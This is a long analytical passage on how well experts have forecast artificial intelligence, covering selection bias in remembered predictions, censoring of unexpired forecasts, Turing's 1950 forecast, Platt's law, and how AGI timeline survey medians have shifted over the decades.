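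Tetlock's results are only indirect evidence about AI. His experts forecast elections and economic growth, and he studied media attention, whereas Simon and Minsky were already famous for their research. Still, the preference he describes is easy to recognise in the AI record. The familiar list includes Minsky's statement that he was "convinced" machines would master most of the intellect within a generation, but not McCarthy's "five to 500 years". If quoted AI experts differ from their colleagues as Tetlock's did, the list makes the profession look somewhat more overconfident than it was.

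### Correct calls by poor forecasters

The same preference affects which successes people remember. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs would be overrepresented among the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the last fifty years, even though foxes had better averages. His example was Winston Churchill, who is remembered for warning about Nazi Germany from 1933, when most British politicians disagreed. Churchill was just as adamant in opposing self-government for India, and once compared Gandhi to Hitler.

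Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang explained how this can happen in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters. Extreme events are rare, so someone who considers all the evidence will seldom predict one. Those who do are more likely to be people who "overreact to signals", as Fang put it in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. They make many extreme predictions, and some come true.

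Suppose inflation surges in 5 quarters out of 100. A jumpy analyst predicts a surge 40 times and catches 4 of the 5. A careful analyst predicts a surge twice and catches 1. Anyone who looks only at the five surges will prefer the jumpy analyst. But the jumpy analyst is wrong in 37 quarters, with 36 false alarms and 1 missed surge, while the careful analyst is wrong in 5.

For real data, Denrell and Fang used three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a 2013 interview with Denrell, reports that the analyst with the most correct predictions of unusual events (six) also had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, compared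 with 17.4 percent for the others.

Denrell also described the economist Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the closest in the last period studied. Sohn had expected high inflation when most forecasters expected it to stay low. Sohn attributed this forecast to a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before that, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

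The 41.5 percent may be due in large part to one unlucky period, because the data cover only three years and all the analysts were forecasting the same few economic swings. The argument also doesn't apply to everyone who makes a correct bold prediction. Someone with better information than the rest would also make such predictions and would be right more often, but one correct prediction can't distinguish that person from someone who predicts surges all the time. Denrell went further and said that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all", but three years of data can't support so strong a claim.

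### An accurate forecast in a footnote

Some accurate AI forecasts have been almost forgotten because they were modest. In the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against other rated players. They extended the trend and predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997, and Deep Blue beat him that year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the forecast in a footnote as an exception, since most attempts to forecast AI progress "have not been very effective".

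Simon's 1957 forecast was about the same achievement and was wrong by thirty years. It is one of the four best-known AI forecasts, while few people outside the field have heard of the correct one. This looks like bias towards failures, but there are other possible explanations. Predicting two years ahead is much easier than predicting ten, especially when a program is already close to the champion's level. Simon's forecast is also more interesting to historians because he was making a claim about a new science when its programs could barely play.

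Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the 1995 forecast was accurate because chess strength has a widely accepted measure. Human-level AI has no such measure, so the forecast was of little use in arguments about it. Anyone who judges AI forecasters only by what they said about human-level AI leaves out the questions they had the best chance of getting right.

### Lists of failed pessimists

People who think that human-level AI could be close have their own list of experts who were too pessimistic. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but three years later he oversaw the first one. The list also includes Rutherford's remark about "moonshine", which Google DeepMind's safety paper quotes. People who cite these examples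 usually conclude that a technology can be very near even when the people building it think it is decades away.

This list has the same faults as the familiar one. A pessimist gets onto it only if the technology arrived, preferably soon after the forecast. Anyone who told RAND's panels in 1964 that their dates for fusion power and a Moon base were much too early was right, but a writer looking for failed pessimists has no use for that example. Denrell makes a similar point about people who thought Elvis or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed. Those judgments were probably sensible given what was known at the time, but people went looking for them after the musicians succeeded.

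Fermi's forecast may not have been a mistake. If he was 90 percent confident, he allowed a 10 percent chance that the chain reaction would work. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says "90 percent" will be wrong about one time in ten, and will look foolish in a list that includes only those errors.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Wright's example is enough to show that an expert can be wrong about a breakthrough only two years away. The list is therefore a fair answer to anyone who says that AI can't be near because leading researchers don't expect it. But it can't show how often such surprises happen. Measuring that would require collecting leading researchers' doubts about many technologies, including the ones that never worked.

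### Praise for forecasters who proved right

Optimists get attention after their forecasts come true. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber compared them to people who foresee stock market crashes. After a crash, he wrote, one can nearly always find some "prophet in the desert" who predicted it but had few followers beforehand.

In 2026 Dylan Matthews wrote a generous piece of this kind. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls attending a 2015 conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He was a journalist at the time, and published an article criticizing the movement's growing interest in the dangers of AI. He now calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong, and says he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much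 more". (He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has supported much of this community's work.)

Matthews is right that the people he met in 2015 correctly expected AI to improve quickly and matter enormously, but his evidence for trusting their forecasts today varies in quality. The strongest evidence is the record of Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who predicted at the end of 2024 what would happen in AI during 2025. Matthews judged their predictions "very, very accurate", and he also reports their main error, which was to expect too little revenue for AI companies. Because they made several forecasts in advance for a fixed year, readers can see their misses as well as their hits.

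Matthews also credits Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. Matthews put the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion, 25 to 35 percent higher. Crediting Aschenbrenner is reasonable even though his number was too low, because many readers had thought his timetable was far too fast.

The career decisions are weaker evidence. Matthews names several people from the 2015 conference who bet their careers on AI, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. But he is writing after the bet paid off. In other years, people made equally serious bets on technologies that disappointed, and few of them get admiring essays. Denrell describes the same problem in business, where an entrepreneur with one great success may have had "one hit among many failures".

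Matthews briefly mentions one group whose forecasts failed, the Extropians, futurists who were most active in the 1990s. He cites their record as a case of this kind of speculation "going badly wrong". The group partly overlapped with the people he praises, since MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky was a regular on its mailing list. The record looks excellent when it starts in 2015, but it would look worse if it started in the 1990s and included the same circle's other predictions.

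A forecast can move from a list of optimistic predictions to a list of prescient ones. In 2021 Mitchell listed Shane Legg's 2008 forecast for the mid-2020s as an example of renewed optimism. A writer in 2026 could quote it to show that Legg had seen further than most of his colleagues.

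## Why every expired forecast has counted as a failure

Until human-level AI arrives, no forecast of its arrival can come true. If the date has passed, the forecast was wrong, and if the date lies ahead, nobody can score it yet. So every forecast that anyone has scored has failed, and this would be so even if the forecasters as a group were excellent. (Assume for now that no existing machine qualifies.)

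This is an effect of censoring, which in statistics means that some outcomes cannot be observed yet. Medical researchers face it whenever a study ends while some patients are still alive. If they averaged only the survival times of the patients who had died, the disease would look deadlier than it is, because the average would leave out the patients who did best. A record of expired AI forecasts similarly leaves out those with the latest dates, which are the only ones that can still turn out right.

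Anyone who said in 1960 that there would be no human-level AI by 1961 was right, and so was everyone else who predicted it would not arrive by a date that has now passed. Being right in this way is no more a sign of skill than the failure of every forecast that it would arrive by such a date.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an unsigned list from August 2026, has 23 entries and reports that "all but one aimed too soon". Its entry rule makes this result almost inevitable, because a forecast that AI will do something by a certain date can only miss that date by being too early. The exception is Dreyfus's claim that computers could not play competent chess, which had no deadline and which the compiler added as a counterexample. The list includes a warning that it is not a census.

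### Two groups with the same failure rate

Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2040 and that two groups of experts made forecasts in 1970. Group A's dates are spread evenly from 1980 to 2100, so their average is exactly right. Group B's are spread evenly from 1980 to 2010 and average 1995, which is 45 years too early. By 2026 all of B's forecasts have expired, but only some of A's:

share of A's forecasts expired = (2026 − 1980) ÷ (2100 − 1980) = 46 ÷ 120 ≈ 38%

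The table adds a group C, whose members all said 2040.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 2040 | 1995 | 2040 |
| Share expired by 2026 | 38% | 100% | 0% |
| Failures among expired forecasts | 100% | 100% | None to score |
| Average date of expired forecasts | 2003 | 1995 | None |

Groups A and B have the same failure rate. The dates of their failed forecasts also look similar, so someone who collected only failures could hardly tell the two groups apart. Group C, which forecast perfectly, has no record.

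The share of forecasts that have expired does distinguish the groups. If a group's median date is right, half of its forecasts will have expired when AI arrives, so if more than half have expired and AI still hasn't arrived, the median was too early. Group B passed the halfway point in 1995, while Group A won't reach it until 2040.

To calculate this share, we need the unexpired forecasts too, and lists of failures leave them out. We also have to compare forecasts of about the same age, since one from 1970 has had much longer to expire than one from 2010. A low share does not show that a group is accurate. If everyone in a group had predicted 2500, none of their forecasts would have expired yet.

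Censoring also weakens a well-known finding about the original MIRI dataset. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 of the 95 forecasts, or 16 percent, had failed. These had much the same horizons as the rest, and they concluded that recent forecasts could well suffer from the same errors. Sarma and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026. But a forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was 22 years or less. Because forecasts with short horizons fail first, finding short horizons among the failures does not show that short horizons caused them. The similar horizons show that people were still making short-range forecasts in the 2000s, but not that those forecasts were wrong.

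### The 1972 poll fifty years later

Michie's poll is a good place to apply the measure, because it kept the long-range answers along with the short ones.

| Answer in 1972 | Experts | Year it expired | Share of all answers expired by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 | 2% |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 | 27% |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 | 59% |
| More than 50 years | 26 | No date | |

In January 2015, Grace could write that almost three quarters of the answers "still haven't been demonstrated wrong". Seven years later another 20 expired at once. The jump is partly a product of the crude options. If the experts who chose 50 years really held views spread evenly between 20 and 50, about half of the answers had already expired when Grace wrote:

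(17 + 20 × 23 ÷ 30) ÷ 63 ≈ 51%

On either reading, more than half of the forecasts have now expired, so the median expert of 1972 predicted AI too early. This is better evidence for the sceptics' argument than anything on the familiar list, because it covers a whole group of experts rather than the two most quotable. The size of the error depends on when AI arrives. A median forecast of 50 years will have been eight years short if AI arrives in 2030, and 58 years short if it arrives in 2080.

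The 26 experts who chose "more than 50 years" gave no latest date, so their forecasts can never expire. Their answer, the most popular in the poll, did imply that human-level AI would not arrive by 2022. If no machine qualified by then, that implied prediction was correct.

The six forecasts from before 1980 in the corrected MIRI dataset look much more like group B. All had horizons under thirty years, so all had expired by 2010. By then only 27 percent of the poll's answers had expired, or 46 percent if we spread the 50-year answers evenly. Most of the six are older than the poll and had more time to expire, but their age can't explain the whole difference, since even a 1957 forecast with a 50-year horizon wouldn't have expired until 2007. The failure rate is 100 percent in both sets.

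### What censoring does not excuse

Simon's forecast for 1980 was wrong, and it would still be wrong if all his colleagues had given perfect dates. It counts against his judgment and his method, which relied heavily on a few early programs. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, is similarly strict about its own forecasts. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. A year later its compilers marked this as a miss. The prediction later came true, but they let the miss stand because they held that a forecast must be able to fail by its deadline.

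How much a miss should count depends on how confident the forecaster was. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that one person may "predict" the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another the year when it seems almost certain. If the predicted year passes without human-level AI, a forecaster who gave it a 50 percent chance had allowed a 50 percent chance of that outcome, while one who gave it 95 percent had allowed only 5 percent, so the miss is ten times stronger evidence against the second forecaster. Simon didn't hedge when he wrote that machines "will be capable". The experts in the 1972 poll don't seem to have been able to state their confidence, as Muehlhauser (2016) points out.

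A long wait is also evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose someone in 1960 thought it equally likely that human-level AI was easy, with a 90 percent chance of arriving by 1980, or hard, with a 10 percent chance. When 1980 passed without it, the probability that the problem was easy should have fallen from 50 percent to:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

This is a good reason to expect AI later, and it requires no assumption about whether experts are biased. But people can easily count it twice, by moving experts' dates back because of the long wait when the experts have already done so. Many researchers had become more cautious by the late 1970s. Muehlhauser cites the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who remembered "explosive growth" at the MIT laboratory in 1974. When Hillis joined it a few years later, "the problems were looking more difficult".

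Censoring may also make the forecasts worse. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts do best when they quickly learn whether their guesses were right, and note that most people who forecast human-level AI never find out. An expert who said "50 years" in 1972 had probably retired before the date came. Those who said 10 or 20 years could learn only that they had been too early.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting smaller achievements. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares experts' forecasts from 2016 with what happened. The experts expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about the middle of 2021, but none had done so when the magazine checked. Because some of the predicted events have happened, readers can see forecasts that were too late as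 well as ones that were too early.

Forecasting errors can be small when the forecast looks only one year ahead and the outcome is measured exactly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, against an actual score of 40.7 percent. For computer-use tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. On Cybench, a test of computer security skills, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. These results are evidence against the idea that AI forecasts always expect progress too soon, though they don't show how well the same people can forecast human-level AI decades ahead.

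### Turing's forecast for 2000

Human-level AI has no agreed test, so two people can look at the same machine and disagree about whether a forecast has come true. Turing tried to avoid this problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game. He thought that defining "think" by common usage would mean answering the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he called "absurd".

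Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The machine had to fool questioners at least 30 percent of the time. Armstrong and Sotala's paper gives this figure in its introduction, but a page later it shortens the forecast to "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". Readers of the short version could reasonably imagine a much harder test.

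No program is known to have met Turing's standard by 2000. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent of the time with the same instructions. Both rates are far above 30 percent, so Turing's forecast had come true by 2025 at the latest. He allowed 50 years and it took at most 75, which is proportionally a much smaller error than Simon's forecast for chess, which allowed 10 years for something that took 40.

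The same experiment shows how low Turing's threshold is. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that turns much of what people type back into questions, fooled participants 23 percent of the time. That was only seven percentage points below the threshold and slightly better than GPT-4o, a far more capable system also used as a baseline. Fooling an average questioner for five minutes is clearly not the same as achieving human-level AI.

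A longer test can give a different result. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. They concluded that claims that a machine had passed were premature. Their model was GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. The five-minute test is the right one for scoring the 1950 forecast because Turing specified five minutes. The unlimited test is closer to his 1952 forecast, which allowed at least a hundred years for a machine that could face any questions.

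Other experiments use the name "Turing test" for a different procedure. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), more than 3,800 people each made a single judgment about ready-made answers from humans and from GPT-4 or GPT-5, and the AI models also served as interrogators. A forecast that a machine will "pass the Turing test" doesn't specify which of these experiments should decide it.

A scorekeeper could list Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as either a success or unresolved without misquoting him. By the five-minute standard, the prediction had come true by 2025. But under the rules of his bet with Kapor, each judge questions each candidate for two hours, and that bet remains open.

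Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that they were often too imprecise to judge. Even when a forecast was precise, the information needed to score it could be hard to find.

### Human-level AI in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues describe eight definitions of artificial general intelligence. Their main definition, based on economically valuable work, does not specify which tasks qualify or how many count as "most". A stricter one requires a system to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another, transformative AI, concerns effects on society. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, which has not happened.

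One definition of general intelligence divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scores AI on each. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with severe weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. Newer systems are more capable than GPT-5, but no average can establish whether a system has general intelligence, because abilities are so uneven. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80 percent of areas could be close to general intelligence or far from it, depending on what remains.

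Most experts quoted on human-level AI in 2026 said it was still to come. They include the laboratory leaders who expected it within a few years, LeCun, and the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's own members decide the outcome of its question, which is close to the opinion poll that Turing thought absurd. Prediction websites usually set concrete criteria, which are easier to score. But Sarma and colleagues warn that these criteria also tend to be easier to meet than what most people mean by AGI, which probably makes the sites' dates earlier.

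Experts who use the same words may have different events in mind. Kruel asked his interviewees about machines roughly as good as humans at several kinds of intellectual work. AI Impacts notes that the AI researcher Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, though not necessarily with the same capabilities. Nils Nilsson chose to answer about machines that could do around 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people, so the same machine could prove one of them right and the other wrong.

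The gap between building a system and using it widely also causes confusion. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right.

Whether the familiar forecasts have come true depends heavily on their wording. Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years includes physical work, and after 66 years machines still can't do all of that. Minsky wrote only that "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm within about 30 years. If judges decided that the systems of 2026 had reached that point, his forecast would have taken 59 years to come true, which would still be a bad miss but one of known size. If the same judges also decided that these systems had adult human-level intelligence, the wording of Michie's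 poll, the experts who said 50 years in 1972 would have been only four years too early.

### When late forecasts become errors

Once people agree that a threshold has been met, they can score forecasts that were too late. If they accepted the systems of 2026 as human-level AI, the survey medians of 2040 to 2060 that Mitchell quoted would be 14 to 34 years too late. Armstrong's old guess of 2207 would be 181 years too late, a larger error than any on the familiar list. Without that agreement, none of these dates can appear in a collection of failed forecasts today.

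Some forecasts of narrower achievements have already turned out to be too late. In 2016, experts expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026. According to Asterisk, that forecast was five years too late.

Forecasts that give a probability can also turn out too cautious. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' 2025 panel gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave about 81 percent or more, and another quarter gave about 30 percent or less. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict, because it depended on an unknown insight.

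A common way to score such a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better. If AI solves one of the problems by 2040, or substantially helps to, the scores are:

- 81 percent: (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04
- 60 percent: (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16
- 30 percent: (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

In that case the experts who gave the highest probability do best, but one event is little evidence to judge them by. The timing of scoring also creates a bias, because such a question can be scored before the end of 2040 only if the event has happened. Anyone who scores a batch of these forecasts early will therefore find only events that happened, and the forecasters will look too cautious. The old forecasters of human-level AI looked too bold, because the only results available were dates that had passed without it.

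## Is AI always predicted to be twenty years away?

People often answer forecasts of human-level AI with the joke that it has always been twenty years away. This is a broader criticism than the familiar list of a few men who were wrong, because it implies that forecasters in every period give the same comfortable estimate, whatever the state of the technology. If that were true, a predicted date would reflect only forecasters' habits and give us no information about AI.

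Physicists have long put up with an older version, in which fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. The number varies for AI too. Some people say twenty years, some say 15 to 25, and "Platt's law" says thirty. The joke also mixes up three claims:

- Individual forecasters keep moving their dates back, so their horizons never shrink.
- At any given time, about twenty years is the commonest answer.
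- Each generation of forecasters names the same horizon as the one before.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, twenty years could have been the most common answer in 2010 even if most researchers in 1970 had said fifty.

### Platt's law

The law is named after the writer Charles Platt, but his recorded remark is vaguer than the law. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and added that Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts "have been making claims like this for 30 years". The thirty years in Platt's remark refers to how long enthusiasts had been making such claims. They presumably predicted horizons similar to Vinge's, but the best-known forecasts of the early 1960s were shorter, such as Simon's twenty years and Good's sixteen.

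When people repeat a forecast of "thirty years" without its original date, the predicted date moves later. Vinge therefore also gave calendar years for his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In a 2003 note, he still thought this range reasonable.

By 2022 the remark had become a rule called Platt's law. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* states it as the principle that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made, though he admits that it isn't exact. Yudkowsky had used the law to argue against Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and when someone could afford it. Cotra's median date was 2052, which was 32 years away.

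Alexander found the agreement on dates around 2050 suspicious. Cotra's estimates of the computation required ran from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations, yet four of her six methods gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The forecasting website Metaculus also had a median of 2052. When Alexander replaced several of Cotra's assumptions with ones he preferred, her median moved only to about 2065. The agreement could mean that different methods were converging on the truth, or that everyone was adjusting their estimates towards a date that sounded respectable.

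There is also a more innocent explanation. Cotra assumed that training would become twice as efficient every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years. While all three trends last, and taking 2.5 years for the first, the amount of training that someone can afford grows each year by a factor of:

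2^(1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) ≈ 2.5

At that rate, available computation grows a thousandfold in less than eight years, so two people who disagree a thousandfold about how much computation human-level AI needs will disagree by less than eight years about when it will arrive. Exponential growth turns huge differences in these estimates into modest differences in the predicted dates, even if nobody is aiming for a particular date. This doesn't explain why the dates clustered thirty years ahead rather than fifteen, so it doesn't fully answer the pessimist's suspicion.

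### Forecasters who moved their dates

I. J. Good is a clear example of a forecaster whose predicted date moved later. His central date was 1979 when he forecast in 1959 (20 years away) and 1994 when he forecast in 1970 (24 years away).

Other forecasters have kept to their dates, though they may still turn out to be wrong. Vinge repeated his range after ten years, when its far end was 27 years away instead of 37. Kurzweil called a computer passing the Turing test by 2029 one of his "key (and consistent) predictions", in a passage that Armstrong and Sotala quote.

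Some prominent predicted dates have moved closer in recent years. According to Sarma and colleagues, Cotra changed her median to around 2040 in 2022, cutting her horizon from 32 years to 18. If she had chosen a figure of about thirty years because it sounded reasonable, she should have stayed near it. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that in autumn 2024 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI might be as little as ten years away. By the following January his estimate was three to five years. Because the first figure was an early possibility and the second was a best guess, his expectations may have changed more than the numbers did. In June 2026 he said "only a few years out now", which is too vague to show whether his date had moved again.

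These well-documented cases are not a random sample. The corrected MIRI dataset is little help for estimating how common each pattern is, because AI Impacts kept only one forecast from anyone who had made several within ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better suited because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, but the panel's first results came out only in late 2025.

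### The commonest answer

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about AI forecasts on the 95 dated predictions in the original MIRI dataset. According to the first, the Maes-Garreau law, experts predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

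The second theory was that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala divided the predictions into 62 by "experts" and 33 by "non-experts", and counted how many had horizons of 16 to 25 years:

| Group | Predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts" | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| "Non-experts" | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| Both | 95 | 34 | 36% |

In its results section, the paper fairly describes the expert figure as "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range. A third of the predictions in one ten-year window is a definite peak, but almost two thirds fell outside it, and the paper also reports that experts' dates were commonly fifty years apart. In its conclusion, the paper drops the qualifier "weak" and refers to evidence that experts were "systematically preferring" such dates.

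Armstrong's practice of taking the midpoint of a range may have added to the peak around twenty years. If he treated "within forty years" as a range, he would have recorded it as a prediction of twenty years. It isn't clear how often this happened.

The 15 predictions that had already failed had time horizons similar to those of the newer ones, but because of censoring, this is weak evidence that the newer ones have the same faults.

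One possible motive for predicting AI in twenty years is that forecasters can claim to be working on something important, but will probably have moved on or retired before anyone can check. If forecasters thought this way, their horizons should depend on their age. A sixty-year-old researcher could safely say ten years, while a thirty-year-old would need to say more than thirty years. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between age and horizon in the corrected dataset (r = −0.017). This counts against the idea that people work out a safe date for themselves, though they may still repeat a number they have heard from others.

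The 95 predictions are also a small share of those people have made. *Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) cites AI Impacts' count of around 1,300 public predictions as of 2018, including survey responses.

### A spreadsheet error

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace noticed in 2016 that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It did have eight columns recording how each person had arrived at a prediction, with labels such as "outside view", "causal model" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label was on 62 predictions and missing from the other 33, which matches the sizes of the two groups in the paper. Sotala suggested that this column must have been the source of the split, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was based on an error.

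The "expert" label seems to have meant that a prediction relied on the unexplained judgment of an expert, either the forecaster or someone the forecaster had consulted. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a "non-expert", while a journalist who relied on researchers could count as an "expert". The expert group included Brad Darrach, who wrote the disputed article in *Life*, but not the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel. Five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appeared in both groups, so the paper's comparison was partly between predictions by the same people.

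Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, and another thirty or so that were doubtful for other reasons. The mistake leaves open whether experts and non-experts differ, and the small numbers would have made that hard to settle anyway. With groups of 62 and 33, the two shares would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

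The count for both groups together doesn't depend on the split, so the peak at 16 to 25 years survives. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again, using AI Impacts' categories and a wider window of 10 to 25 years:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
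| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong concluded that every group except "others" still tended to choose 10 to 25 years over other dates. But the groups now look different, contrary to what the 2012 paper reported. Among AI researchers who did not work on AGI, nearly three quarters chose a date outside that range, and almost as many chose more than 75 years as chose 10 to 25. "Twenty years away" describes the predictions of AGI researchers and futurists much better than those of the rest of the field.

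Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". His percentages are consistent with counts of 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others. If those counts are right, different dates from three of the seven AGI researchers would have lowered that group's share from 54 to 31 percent.

### Whether every generation says the same

Later writers presented the peak as constant over time. In 2016 Müller and Bostrom wrote in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", "no matter at what point ...". They cited a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and a colleague, and linked to the MIRI dataset. Sarma and colleagues went further in 2026, crediting "early expert surveys" with revealing a persistent bias towards 15 to 25 years, regardless of when anyone asked.

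The source Sarma and colleagues cite for this claim draws on a collection of public statements, in which each of the few surveys counted as a single entry. Language models wrote most of their report, and the human reviewers list exaggerated confidence in a source's claims among the faults they had to correct. The reviewers may have missed one such fault here, but Müller and Bostrom had overstated the same finding ten years earlier without using language models.

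Müller and Bostrom's own paper contains some of the best evidence against the claim. It prints the full count from the 2006 vote at AI@50, which they had obtained from the organisers. The audience included all the surviving participants in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. On the first day, they voted on how soon, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence":

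| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Three people out of 123 chose the answer that included twenty years. A hundred, or 81 percent, said more than fifty years or never. (Adding the rounded shares gives 82 percent.)

The wording probably explains some of this pessimism. It echoes the Dartmouth proposal, which spoke of simulating "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". A machine could do intellectual work as well as people without simulating every aspect of the human mind, and someone who thought that machines would never have feelings might have voted "never" for that reason alone. The same audience was less pessimistic about understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Only 14 percent said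 "never" to that, and 25 percent expected it within 25 years. Still, the vote shows that this audience of AI researchers in 2006 didn't automatically answer "twenty years".

Other group forecasts support the same conclusion. Most of the figures below come from Müller and Bostrom's review of earlier polls and from Sarma and colleagues, with each median date converted into years from the forecast.

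| Year | Group | Median horizon in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie's computer scientists | 50, or about 42 if some rounded up |
| 2006 | AI@50 audience | More than 50 |
| 2009 | AGI conference | 21, 31 or 36, depending on the milestone |
| 2011 | Future of Humanity Institute conference | 39 |
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | About 27 |
| 2016 | Survey of AI researchers | 45 |
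| 2022 | Survey of AI researchers | 38 |
| 2023 | Survey of AI researchers | 24 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's panel | About 31 |

These groups differed in expertise and answered different questions, so the table can't show a reliable trend. But if people always predicted 15 to 25 years, most of the medians should fall in that range, and only two do. One comes from respondents at the AGI conference, who expected a machine to pass an exam for nine-year-olds in 21 years. The same people expected a machine to do research worthy of a Nobel prize in 36 years. Platt's thirty years is closer to the typical median than twenty is, though it is far from the longest ones.

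The median forecast in the surveys of researchers was 45 years away in 2016 and 38 in 2022. It first fell within about two decades in 2023, when the median was 2047. Sarma and colleagues note that this date "still falls within the characteristic two-decade window", and leave open whether recent progress has broken the pattern, but the earlier surveys in this series did not show that pattern.

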